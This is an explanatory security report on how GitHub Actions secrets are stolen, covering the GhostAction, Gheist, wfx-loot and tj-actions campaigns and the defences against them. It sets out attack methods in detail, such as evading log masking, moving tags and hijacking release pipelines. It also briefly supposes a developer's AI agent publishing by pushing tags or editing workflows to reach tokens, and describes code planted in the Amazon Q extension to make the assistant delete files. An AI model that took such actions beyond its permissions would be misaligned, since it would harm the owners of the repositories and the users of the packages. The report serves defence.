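GitHub stores secrets at the organization, repository and environment levels. Its guide to limiting their use gives examples of a chat bot's token that many repositories use to post updates, stored at the organization level, a token that only one application needs, stored at the repository level, and separate credentials for the test and production versions of a website, stored in environments.

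| Level | Repositories that can use the secret | What a job must name | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | All, only private and internal ones, or a chosen list | The secret | Cloud key |
| Repository | One | The secret | npm token and database password |
| Environment | One | The secret and the environment | None |

These levels limit which repositories and jobs can use a credential, but they don't by themselves limit which people can. The guide describes an imaginary company that keeps its production credential in an environment. Without further settings, someone with write access can create a branch, change a workflow there to name the production environment, and deploy with the credential. Approval and branch rules on the environment can prevent this, but a new environment has none.

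A workflow can request secrets by name or request every secret available to it at once, and attackers have used both methods. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, discovered the GhostAction campaign, in which the attacker read each repository's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then pushed a new workflow that requested those secrets. In the example, this method would find the npm token and the database password but miss the cloud key, because none of the library's workflows mentions it.

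A later campaign would have taken the cloud key too. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes the campaign's tool, which requested every secret the repository could use. If the repository had environments, the tool listed them and ran a job for each, so it also reached environment secrets, which are often production credentials.

### Why masking doesn't protect a secret

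GitHub searches each job's log for the values of its secrets and replaces them with asterisks. This helps when, for example, a developer prints all of a program's settings and forgets that one of them is a password. It does little against someone who wants the password, because they can print it in a different form.

GitHub's guidance on compromised runners says that masking, which filters secrets out of logs, "is not a true security boundary". The rules of GitHub's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, say that the filter looks for secrets in plain text and common encodings. The program doesn't pay for reports that someone can deliberately print a secret in an unusual encoding. McCarthy and Ramati describe a narrower filter that catches only exact matches. Whichever description is right, Gheist's workflow printed secrets in a form that the filter missed, and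 the tool downloaded the log through GitHub's API.

Runners normally have internet access, so code in a job can also send a secret directly to an outside server without writing it to the log, as GhostAction's workflows did. Gheist used only GitHub's log and API, so a security team watching for connections to unknown servers would have seen nothing unusual.

### The job as the boundary

Workflow authors often give a secret to only one step of a job, such as the step that uploads a package, but GitHub treats the whole job as "a single trust domain". Code in any step can read the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, the secrets passed to the job and the files on the runner, and can influence every later step. GitHub therefore rejects bug bounty reports in which code in one step reaches something meant for another.

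GitHub accepts a report if it shows that code can escape from its job, for example by reaching another repository, another job's secrets or another customer's runner, or that a credential meant for one job still works after it should have expired. It also accepts reports in which files from an untrusted job overwrite files that a more privileged job uses.

Suppose the example's release job runs a build script and then passes the npm token to an upload step. A changed build script can alter the program that the upload step will run. That program will receive the token, so the script doesn't have to find it during the build. A package that the build installs could do the same.

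Moving the build into a separate job with no secrets would keep the npm token away from the build script, but only if whoever pushes the code can't edit the workflow. The release job would still publish whatever the build produced, so the package would remain unprotected.

According to GitHub, the runner clears from its memory any secrets that the workflow doesn't reference, but a determined attacker can recover those it does reference, along with GITHUB_TOKEN. So if a job references only the database password, a changed test shouldn't be able to find the cloud key in memory. GITHUB_TOKEN's short life gives little protection, because an automated attack can use the token within a fraction of a second of obtaining it.

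### What self-hosted runners add

Jobs on GitHub's own runners run with full administrator control of the machine. GitHub allows this because it doesn't reuse the machines and puts each one on its own virtual network. A company can supply its own machine instead, called a self-hosted runner, which may stay in use for months. It may hold files from earlier jobs and other programs' credentials, and it may be connected to the company's internal network.

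On October 19, 2026, one version of the Gheist tool began adding a second job aimed at such machines. According to McCarthy and Ramati, the job searched files for 31 kinds of token, read the settings of every running program, and tried to obtain the credentials that a cloud provider gives to the machine itself. It also used Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers, to reach files on the host machine. The job's bugs included looking for the wrong runner key file and failing to collect Google Cloud or Azure tokens.

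None of these credentials has to be a GitHub secret, so a review of the repository's settings would not reveal them.

### GhostAction in September 2025

GitGuardian learned of the campaign on September 5, 2025, through FastUUID, a small Python package that larger projects use. Three days earlier, someone using a maintainer's account had pushed a workflow called "Github Actions Security". The workflow sent the project's token for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, to an outside server. The attacker could then have published a malicious version of FastUUID, but GitGuardian found no sign of one. PyPI made the project read-only shortly after noon on September 5, and the maintainer removed the workflow about 20 minutes later.

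The same account had pushed similar workflows to at least five other public repositories and, by GitGuardian's estimate, ten private ones. GitGuardian then searched its records of GitHub commits and found the same pattern across 327 users and 817 repositories. It counted 3,325 stolen secrets, most commonly credentials for Docker Hub (a registry for container images), GitHub and npm. Several companies had malicious workflows in their Python, Rust, JavaScript and Go repositories at the same time.

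GitGuardian confirmed that the workflow ran in FastUUID but did not publish a count of runs for the whole campaign. It probably based its total of stolen secrets on those named in the workflows, since it could see the commits but not what reached the attacker. Some of those secrets may have expired or never existed, but affected developers told GitGuardian that attackers were already using stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and database credentials.

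By the time GitGuardian began warning maintainers, 100 of the 817 repositories had already removed the workflow. It posted warnings in 573 of the others, and the rest could not receive one. The attacker's server address stopped working that afternoon. On September 9 the attacker pushed about 500 more commits with a new address, but only 14 of the repositories were new. GitGuardian had identified 24 npm and PyPI packages at immediate risk, but had seen no malicious release when it disclosed the campaign.

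GitGuardian didn't establish how the attacker got into the accounts. It found no victims in common with the s1ngularity attack on Nx a few days earlier, and considered the two attacks probably unrelated.

### Megalodon and Hades in 2026

On May 18, 2026, an attacker pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* (2026) takes these figures from SafeDep, a software security company. The commits carried the names of automated accounts such as "build-bot", so they looked like routine maintenance.

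The attacker used two kinds of workflow. One ran on every push and pull request and took cloud credentials, SSH keys and many other secrets. The other replaced a project's existing workflow and ran only on request, which someone with a suitable token could make later through GitHub's API. The figure of 5,561 therefore counts repositories that received a malicious workflow, which may never have run in some of them.

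*Introducing Secret Exfiltration Protection for GitHub Actions* (Sharma, 2026) describes Megalodon as one of several campaigns that began with a stolen developer token. Sharma says all of Megalodon's targets allowed direct pushes without review. The post announces a StepSecurity product for stopping such attacks, so the company has an interest in presenting existing controls as inadequate, but the rules on when workflows run support the post's main point.

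SafeDep discovered Megalodon through malicious versions of Tiledesk, an open-source chat program, that appeared on npm between May 19 and 21. The maintainer had published them from the altered repository without noticing the change. Write access to the repository was therefore enough for the attacker to get malicious code into the package without using the maintainer's npm account.

According to Sharma, a June 2026 campaign called Hades used a stolen token to push a workflow to a temporary branch rather than the main one. It saved every secret to a file attached to the run, downloaded the file, and then deleted the run and the branch. There was no pull request for anyone to review. Sharma attributes Hades to the actor behind Miasma, which spread from developers' computers. GitHub disabled 73 repositories after Miasma reached Microsoft's Azure organizations. Sharma doesn't say how many repositories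 Hades affected.

### Which reports from autumn 2026 describe the same campaign

Security companies published many reports between September and November 2026, covering at least four campaigns: Gheist, Testmetest, wfx-loot and a return of GhostAction. Some of the headlines are easy to confuse.

Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* and StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describe the same attack under different names. Accounts based on each company's research give the same title for the attacker's pull requests, "docs: dependency audit notes", and the same branch name. The counts in November's news stories come from Aikido.

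*New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes the GhostAction workflows that the security company Socket had reported a month earlier. Its headline resembles those of reports on wfx-loot, but it appeared on November 9, the day before wfx-loot began.

Gheist and GhostAction overlapped in time, but McCarthy and Ramati consider them separate because GhostAction used different workflow files and sent secrets to its own server. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) treats Gheist and Testmetest as separate campaigns that both relied on stolen developer credentials.

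### GhostAction's return

GitGuardian found that GhostAction's workflows returned to 772 public repositories belonging to 373 users and organizations between August 31 and September 30, 2026. The workflows requested 2,577 secrets. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports these figures alongside two other companies' counts for October.

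StepSecurity traced the attacker's use of two well-known maintainers' accounts. On October 8, the attacker used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine Pyxel, to push a workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, the attacker used Henry Wu's account to reach 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Those repositories included athenadriver, an Uber-owned project that Wu originally wrote. Some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attacker went through every repository the accounts could change without choosing targets.

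Socket's figures are harder to reconcile. Its report is titled *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), but the Hacker News article published the same day puts Socket's count at more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories since October 7. The larger count covers many more accounts than the two StepSecurity followed. Poireault reports that the workflow had run in affected repositories but doesn't say how many.

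The attacker most likely used personal access tokens that had leaked through credential dumps or infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from people's computers. As in 2025, the workflow looked like a security check and requested secrets by name. It now also searched the repository's files and full history for cloud and AI service keys. These were keys that developers had committed by mistake, not GitHub secrets, and some remained in the history after being deleted from the current files. Anyone can search a public repository's history, so stealing these keys from one didn't require write access.

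On October 9 the workflow was still on the main branches of the repositories Socket examined. Socket had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the registry for Rust packages. *GhostActionがGitHubの94リポジトリに認証情報窃取マルウェアを混入、偽フォントとVS Code自動タスクを悪用* (三村, 2026) reports a second stage of the campaign, in which the attacker altered 94 repositories using fake font files and automatic tasks for the code editor VS Code. Such tasks can run on the computer of someone who opens the project, so this stage could reach developers as well as pipelines.

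### Gheist and private repositories

Wiz began tracking Gheist on September 15, 2026, and recovered more than 13,500 branches that the tool had created from more than 850 compromised accounts. Most of the credentials that Wiz could trace came from infostealer logs or earlier attacks on software projects, including a March compromise of the security scanner Trivy.

The attack failed in public repositories. Since July 28, GitHub has held workflow runs that it considers potentially malicious until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting. The hold didn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves. GitHub's audit logs recorded runs there that finished and that the tool then deleted.

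AWS's logs provided separate evidence, recording organizations' own workflows as they ran on the attacker's branches and signed in to AWS with their normal roles. Creating the branches had started the organizations' ordinary jobs as well as the malicious one. Such logs can reveal an attack even if someone has deleted the run from GitHub.

In some large organizations, the tool switched between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes and copied private repositories before adding its workflow. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organization to list the contents of its AWS secret store. In *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, Zorz (2026) points out that Wiz doesn't say how the attacker obtained those credentials. They may have come from the pipeline, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

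Gheist was still active on October 24. By then, about two thirds of the accounts involved were no longer available on GitHub. McCarthy and Ramati thought this was probably because GitHub was acting on their reports.

### wfx-loot

The wfx-loot attacker began by testing which repositories each stolen token could change. From November 10, 2026, compromised accounts opened pull requests that contained no malware. Aikido counted 4,837 such accounts, which opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. About a sixth of the pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could change as a collaborator or organization member.

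Only some of these repositories received the malware. StepSecurity searched GitHub on the morning of November 12 and found more than 63,000 of the test pull requests, but wrote that the attacker had pushed the stealer to thousands of repositories. Zorz reported that the attacker had pushed it to tens of thousands, which appears to confuse the tests with the attack. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* distinguishes between them.

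The malware ran in about 3% of the tested repositories. The Hacker News gave Aikido's figure as at least 1,806 and TechRadar as at least 1,835, possibly because Aikido was still updating its count. Each run could expose several credentials, some of which could give access to other systems.

The attacker had valid tokens, so they didn't need a flaw in GitHub Actions. Most of the activity used credentials such as personal access tokens. StepSecurity also found 173 test pull requests, from 19 accounts, made with tokens that allow an app belonging to the hosting company Fly.io to act on its users' behalf. StepSecurity hadn't established how the attacker got the Fly.io app's tokens and found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io.

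The attacker sometimes put the malware in an existing workflow, sometimes in a new one on a temporary branch, and sometimes in a script that ran when the pipeline installed npm packages. StepSecurity also found it in shell scripts that pipelines already used, so withholding the workflow permission wouldn't have blocked every version of the attack. The attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the run within a minute.

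Zorz reported that the malware could also forge passing status checks to get past branch protection, a weakness that Gu and colleagues had described in 2023.

Malicious code also reached two package registries, in one version of a PHP package on Packagist, the main registry for PHP, and in two versions of a Go module. In the Go module, the code was only in a workflow file, which Go doesn't run when someone builds the module. Aikido thought these releases might be a side effect of automatic publishing. At least 50 of the compromised users appeared to publish packages, but Aikido judged that the attacker was mainly after pipeline secrets.

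New test pull requests were still appearing every few minutes on November 12, and about 90% of the existing ones remained open. That day the attacker stopped sending stolen data to the servers researchers had identified and began sending it through Telegram, so blocking the published server addresses no longer helped.

### What the counts measure

The largest number in each report usually describes how many repositories the attacker reached. Far fewer reports establish how many ran the malicious code.

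| Campaign | Who counted | Repositories reached | Repositories where the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, September 2025 | GitGuardian | 817, then 14 more | Confirmed in FastUUID, with no overall count |
| Megalodon, May 2026 | SafeDep | 5,561 | No count |
| GhostAction, August 31 to September 30, 2026 | GitGuardian | 772 public repositories | No count |
| GhostAction, from October 7, 2026 | Socket | Tens of thousands | Some, with no count |
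| Gheist, from September 2026 | Wiz | More than 13,500 branches | None of the public ones checked, but some private ones |
| wfx-loot, from November 2026 | Aikido | 61,764 tested, of which thousands received the malware | At least 1,806 or 1,835 |

Some repositories were hit by more than one campaign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The GhostAction rows for 2026 cover different periods, so GitGuardian's count in the hundreds doesn't contradict Socket's in the tens of thousands.

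All of these counts come from security vendors, who sell defenses against such attacks and so have a reason to lead with the largest number. But much of the evidence was public, and other researchers could check it. StepSecurity named some of the repositories it studied and got its total from GitHub's own search. GitHub confirms the general pattern in *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*, which describes attackers stealing secrets to publish malicious packages and reach more projects.

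The counts can also be too low. Outside researchers generally can't see private repositories, which is where Gheist succeeded and where companies are likely to keep valuable production credentials. The wfx-loot malware had settings for private repositories too. Deleted runs make it harder to tell what happened in public repositories.

### Stolen tokens that keep working

Many victims were hit by more than one campaign. McCarthy and Ramati found that 57 accounts from Gheist's first phase had also been hit by Megalodon four months earlier. Accounts that GhostAction hit in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot in November. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the malware into GhostAction's workflow files. Aikido still judged that different people were probably responsible.

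Other attackers used the same pool of accounts for different purposes. On October 6, someone used 391 accounts to rename about 1,461 repositories to make them appear to offer pirated software. On October 18, 25 of the accounts in Gheist's campaign each created a repository that tried to use GitHub's runners for free computing. These cases suggest that stolen tokens circulate among attackers, or that several groups find them in the same leaked collections.

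Removing a malicious workflow does not revoke the token used to push it. Wiz advises victims to revoke that token and replace every repository, organization and environment secret that the affected repository could use. In the example, the company would have to replace the npm token, the database password and the cloud key, including copies of that key in its other projects.

Replacing the secrets may not be enough after a wfx-loot attack, because the malware could create new AWS keys and make an AWS role trust any AWS account. It could also change Azure's settings so that workflows in the compromised repository could still sign in after the company replaced all its tokens. The company would have to find and undo these changes in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

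## Publishing by moving a tag: the tj-actions compromise

When someone pushes a version tag in the example repository, a job must then upload the package to npm with the npm token. A GitHub action needs no upload because the tag itself is the release. Anyone who can move the tag can change what every user of that tag runs, without needing registry credentials.

In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files changed in a commit or pull request, by moving its tags. About 23,000 repositories used the action. The attacker had started in an unrelated project and reached the action through a series of stolen tokens.

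### How a tag becomes a release

A workflow uses an action by naming its repository and a version, such as tj-actions/changed-files@v39. The version can be a tag, a branch or a full commit ID. To publish a new version, the action's author tags a commit and pushes the tag. Each time the job runs, GitHub looks up the commit that the v39 tag currently points to and downloads it to the runner.

Authors also move tags on purpose. GitHub notes in its security roadmap that maintainers typically keep a tag pointing to the latest commit of a major or minor version. Someone who uses v1 then gets bug fixes without editing a workflow. Moving v1 is routine, but a tag for an exact version, such as v1.4.0, can be moved just as easily unless the author has protected it.

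*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, argues that using an action, which looks like an ordinary dependency, amounts to letting someone else run code in the pipeline. That code runs inside the user's job and can read the job's secrets. Referring to an action by tag therefore means trusting everyone who can push to its repository, including people who gain that access later.

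Most workflows refer to actions by tag. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 93.7% of the 382 workflows it sampled referred to at least one action by tag, while 6.3% referred to at least one by commit ID.

### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, is the fullest account of the attack. Palo Alto Networks published it in March 2025 and extended it in April. Gil had described poisoned pipeline execution in 2022.

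The attack began at SpotBugs, an open-source tool that looks for bugs in Java code. On November 28, 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer was having trouble with the pipeline of a smaller repository, sonar-findbugs, and changed a workflow there to use their personal access token. On December 6 the attacker opened a pull request that altered a build script. The workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, so it ran the altered script with access to the maintainer's token, which the attacker stole.

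GitHub later announced that it would block the pull_request_target trigger by default in public repositories from December 2, 2026. Attackers had meanwhile used the trigger against the security scanner Trivy, and Endor Labs reports that more than 10,000 workflows ran the malicious code that followed.

The SpotBugs attacker waited three months, then used the token on March 11, 2025 to invite an account of their own to the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch with a workflow that collected all the repository's secrets, and deleted the branch within a second. One of the secrets was a personal access token belonging to another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a project that publishes actions for checking code.

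The second token could push tags to reviewdog/action-setup, an action that several other reviewdog actions use. At 18:42 UTC that day, the attacker moved the action's v1 tag to a malicious commit. The tag was moved back at 20:31. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) suggests that the attacker reversed the change because they had achieved a narrow goal and wanted to stay hidden.

The reviewdog maintainers first suspected that the attacker had exploited their generous access rules. *reviewdog GitHub Actions are compromised* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the project automatically invited contributors to a team with write access to its action repositories, and that the team had grown to 118 members. Wiz later reported that the attacker had compromised an existing member's account rather than joining by invitation. The maintainers still stopped the invitations and removed write access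 from most of the team, since a token stolen from any of the 118 members could have had the same effect.

### From reviewdog to changed-files

The changed-files repository used reviewdog/action-setup only indirectly. Its pipeline ran tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, another action from the same organization, which used reviewdog/action-setup@v1. According to Gil and colleagues, the malicious code reached the changed-files pipeline this way and took a personal access token belonging to the project's bot account, tj-bot-actions.

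*GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the maintainers confirming that the token was stored as a GitHub Actions secret. They revoked it and said they would stop using personal access tokens in any of the organization's projects. While the token worked, it let the attacker push commits and move tags in changed-files.

All three stolen tokens were personal access tokens stored as pipeline secrets. A job's own short-lived GITHUB_TOKEN, which works in only one repository, would have been much less useful to an attacker. If the first maintainer had used a fine-grained personal token limited to sonar-findbugs, the attacker could not have used it to invite anyone to the main SpotBugs repository.

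### The attempt on Coinbase

The attacker first used changed-files against only the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Coinbase's open-source project agentkit helps developers build AI agents that make blockchain transactions. On March 7, a Coinbase maintainer had added a workflow to agentkit that used changed-files@v39. From March 12, accounts that Gil and colleagues link to the attacker copied agentkit and two other Coinbase repositories, and one of the accounts practised creating and deleting the v39 tag in a fork of changed-files.

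The attacker then made a version of changed-files with code aimed at Coinbase. Agentkit's pipeline ran it at 15:10 UTC on March 14, and the attacker obtained a token with write access to the agentkit repository. An outside researcher alerted Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37.

Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. Gil and colleagues concluded that the attacker had been unable to use Coinbase's secrets or publish its packages. The workflow ran with every write permission available to GITHUB_TOKEN, so the stolen token was probably the GITHUB_TOKEN and may have expired too soon. The workflow file was also named for the project's changelog, so the job may never have received publishing credentials.

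### The moved tags

Twenty minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow, the attacker moved the tags of changed-files to one malicious commit. The move affected 361 tags and took place at 16:57:45 UTC (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). The commit appeared to come from Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates. The attacker had added the commit to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the repository merged automatically.

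From then on, a job that used the action by tag wrote its secrets to its log, in a form that GitHub's masking missed. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories.

Users could not have predicted the attack from a tag's age. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of altered Git tags, recorded the attack in zendesk/changed-files, a copy of the repository. In 340 cases, the tag had stayed the same for at least 148 days before it changed.

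StepSecurity discovered the attack the same day, when its monitoring tool detected the action contacting an unexpected internet address (Sharma 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). GitHub had removed the action by the evening of March 15. The earlier change to reviewdog had gone unreported for almost a week, until the independent researcher Adnan Khan pointed to it.

The reviewdog change was hard to spot partly because it left few records. Gil and colleagues found that GitHub's audit log does not record pushed tag changes for organizations on the free plan. The malicious commit was in a fork, so reviewdog's own branches and pull requests didn't show it either. The researchers had to work out the sequence from event records, workflow logs and commits that GitHub still held. To detect moved tags, a project on the free plan would have to keep its own list of tags and their commits and regularly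 check it against the repository.

### How many repositories exposed secrets

The best available count, from the security company Endor Labs, is that the attack exposed secrets in 218 repositories, about 1% of the 23,000 that used the action. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports Endor Labs' figures. GitGuardian made a separate count, mostly of workflow runs instead of repositories.

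| Stage | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | About 14,000 repositories |
| Ran the relevant workflow during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 runs |
| Exposed secrets in a log | 218 repositories | 261 runs |

The 23,000 figure is the number of repositories that used the action, whether or not their pipelines ran that day. A repository could expose a secret only if it ran the action after the tags moved and before GitHub removed the action. Some ran it just before the tags moved, and others kept running the old code because they referred to the action by commit ID. GitGuardian found a commit ID in 30% of the workflow changes it collected.

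The true number is probably somewhat higher than either count. GitGuardian could not check 256 runs because their owners had already deleted the logs, as security companies had advised. If all 256 had exposed secrets, GitGuardian's total would be 517 runs. Outside researchers also could not count secrets in the logs of private repositories, because only people with access could see them.

Most of the leaked secrets were of little use. Of the 603 that GitGuardian found, 466 were temporary GitHub tokens, and the rest included AWS keys, Docker Hub credentials and personal access tokens. By the time GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only 1% as still valid. Endor Labs also found mostly temporary tokens, and its researcher Henrik Plate explains in SC Media UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* that an attacker has to use such a token during the workflow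 run.

SecurityWeek reported a much larger figure, nearly 160,000 dependents at the third level of the dependency tree that starts from reviewdog/action-setup. This figure indicates how far malicious code might have spread through actions that use other actions, but not how many pipelines ran it.

### What is confirmed and what is inferred

Some links in the chain are better supported by evidence than others. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says only that the reviewdog compromise "potentially" enabled the tj-actions compromise (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, 2025).

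| Link in the chain | Basis |
|---|---|
| The December pull request exposed the SpotBugs maintainer's token | The maintainer confirmed it |
| The attacker used that token to invite a new account | Records of the invitation, which the maintainer verified |
| The second maintainer's token worked in both SpotBugs and reviewdog | An estimate by Gil and colleagues, based on traces of the attack and talks with maintainers |
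| The reviewdog change exposed the tj-actions bot's token | The dependency between the actions and the matching dates; Wiz calls it likely |
| Agentkit ran the version aimed at Coinbase | The log of the agentkit workflow |
| One attacker carried out the whole campaign | Inference from related accounts and similar malicious code |

The attacker's reasons are even less certain. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have waited three months for a valuable project to start using changed-files, since agentkit adopted it only a week before the attack. They leave open why such a careful attacker then moved every tag and printed secrets in public logs, which was bound to attract attention. In SC Media's *GitHub Action attack initially set sights on Coinbase*, Gil connects the wider attack to Coinbase's response. The 20-minute gap is consistent with that connection but doesn't show what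 the attacker hoped to gain.

GitGuardian draws a different conclusion from the use of logs. It thinks the attacker may still have been after one particular repository, because collecting secrets from thousands of logs is slow and most of the tokens would have expired in the meantime. If so, nobody has identified that repository.

### Pinning an action to a commit

Users can protect themselves from moved tags by pinning an action, which means referring to it by its full commit ID. A commit ID always refers to the same code, so moving a tag doesn't affect a workflow that uses the ID. Organizations can require pinning through a GitHub policy.

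Pinning an action to a commit did not protect everyone in March 2025. Five other reviewdog actions used reviewdog/action-setup@v1, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-30154* lists them as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". Even if a user pinned reviewdog/action-typos to a commit, the code in that commit still made the runner fetch whatever v1 of action-setup pointed to. GitHub acknowledges this problem in its roadmap, and also the difficulty of managing commit IDs across many repositories.

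A pinned action also receives no security fixes until someone updates the commit ID. Whoever updates it should check the new commit and confirm that it belongs to the project's own history, because GitHub can show a commit from a fork under the original repository's address, as it did with the malicious reviewdog commits.

Many teams leave updates to Dependabot, which now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, according to *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026). Researchers found the malicious changed-files code within hours, so a three-day delay would have avoided it.

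### Immutable releases and protected tags

An action's author can prevent its tags from moving by turning on a GitHub setting, available since October 2025, that locks a release's tag and attached files when the author publishes it (GitHub, *Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). Nobody can reuse the tag's name, even after deleting the release or the whole repository (GitHub, *Immutable releases*). Someone with a stolen token might still break users' pipelines by deleting a release, but could not send those users to different code under the same tag.

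The setting is optional, and it leaves older releases unlocked unless the author republishes them. It also applies to every new release in a repository, which is awkward for projects that move a tag on purpose. The release tool GoReleaser had a "nightly" tag that always pointed to its latest build. *Moving to Immutable Releases* (caarlos0, 2026) explains that the project had to give each nightly build its own tag before turning the setting on.

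Actions have the same problem with tags such as v1, which many users expect to move. An action's author can lock v1.4.0 as an immutable release and keep v1 as an ordinary tag, but the lock then doesn't protect users of v1. Houwing (2026) points out in *What should @v1 mean?* that the action's author is responsible for keeping v1 consistent with the immutable releases. In its roadmap, GitHub proposes stricter rules for publishing actions, based on immutable releases, but gives no date for them.

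Protected tags suit v1 better. A repository's owners can use GitHub's repository rules to restrict who can create, move and delete tags. They still have to let some person or program move v1, and an attacker who steals those credentials can move it too. The token stolen from tj-actions belonged to the project's bot, so a rule that allowed the bot to move tags would not have stopped the attack.

In the example repository, the company could allow only two maintainers to create version tags. This would block one of the developer's agent's two ways to publish, which is pushing a tag to start the release job. The agent could still change a workflow on a side branch to request the npm token.

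Neither control stops someone with write access from adding bad code to a new version, and an immutable release would preserve that code too.

### Workflow lock files

A lock file lists the exact version of everything a program depends on, including the dependencies of its dependencies. Package managers have long used lock files. GitHub released a public preview of them for GitHub Actions on October 14, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and made them generally available two weeks later, including on the free plan (GitHub, 2026).

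An extension to the gh command-line tool finds every action that a workflow uses, directly or through another action, and records a commit for each in the file .github/workflows/actions.lock. GitHub then runs those commits even if the tags have moved, and requires every action in the workflow to have an entry in that file. The workflow can keep readable version numbers. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) shows the tool replacing long commit IDs with tags such as v7.0.1.

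If this had existed in March 2025, it could have stopped the attack at tj-actions. A lock file in changed-files would have recorded the old commit of reviewdog/action-setup, even though the pipeline used that action only through eslint-changed-files. Moving the v1 tag would then not have given the attacker the bot's token. Agentkit could also have protected itself by locking v39 when it added the workflow on March 7.

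Projects have to adopt lock files one workflow at a time, although administrators can require them across a repository, an organization or an enterprise. songmu sees no reason for users not to adopt them, but notes that some rules for people who publish actions are still under discussion. GitHub warns that locking a dependency does not show that it is safe. If someone creates the lock file while a tag points to malicious code, every later run will use that code until someone updates the file.

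A lock file also protects a project mainly from changes in other people's repositories. Someone who can push to the project itself can edit the lock file on a side branch, or add workflow commands that don't use a third-party action. A token without the workflow permission probably can't change the lock file, because the file is in the workflows directory.

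## Publishing to package registries

A GitHub action's maintainer can release new code by moving a tag, but a package reaches users only after a registry such as npm or PyPI accepts an upload. Someone who can push to the package's repository may be able to copy a registry token out of the pipeline and publish from their own computer. They may also be able to make the project's release workflow publish code they have changed. If the project uses trusted publishing, they can run a job that matches the registry's description of an approved publisher, and the registry will give that job a publishing credential.

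Attackers also hijack packages without touching the repository. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes the attacks on eslint-config-prettier, num2words and @solana/web3.js to phishing.

### Copying the stored registry token

In the example repository, the npm token is a repository secret, so the agent could copy it by pushing a workflow to a side branch. When a person publishes, npm can require two-factor authentication (2FA), which means a second proof of identity such as a security key. A pipeline can't provide that proof, so it may use a token that npm accepts without 2FA. Anyone who copies such a token can publish from any computer, and those releases will not appear in GitHub's pipeline records.

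The token works until it expires or someone revokes it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save some of the tokens they steal and use them in a new campaign weeks or months later.

In August 2025, an attacker who began with no access to the repository copied a token in this way from Nx, the JavaScript build tool. According to the Nx maintainers, a workflow that used the pull_request_target trigger inserted each pull request's title into a command, so an outsider could run commands by writing them into a title. The maintainers had already removed the flaw from their default branch, but the attacker exploited it through an older branch to obtain a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access. The attacker then used that token to start the publishing workflow with their own code, which sent them the npm token.

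The attacker then published malicious versions of Nx and several of its plug-ins directly to npm, which removed them about four hours after the first one appeared. The malware collected credentials from computers that installed it and posted them in more than a thousand public repositories under the victims' accounts. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. Nx has since moved to trusted publishing, so its pipeline no longer holds an npm token that someone could copy.

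### Making the release workflow publish changed code

An attacker can also publish without seeing the registry token. In the example, the agent can do this just by pushing a tag such as v1.4.1 that points to changed code, even without the workflow permission. But the attacker needs write access for each new release, and each release starts a pipeline run that the company can find.

In July 2025, an attacker committed code to the repository of the open-source VS Code extension for Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. AWS's own release process then included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS's security bulletin attributes the attack to an overly permissive GitHub token in the configuration of CodeBuild, its build service, which the attacker used to make the commit.

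AWS released that version on July 17 and a clean replacement about a week later. The added code was meant to make the coding assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS said that the code failed to run because of a syntax error, and that customers' resources were not affected. The extension had nearly a million installations across all its versions.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports a similar attack in October 2026. Attackers used a leaked, unrevoked key for LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, to steal GitHub tokens. They then hijacked a release pipeline and published a malicious package on PyPI.

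### How a job exchanges an OIDC token for a credential

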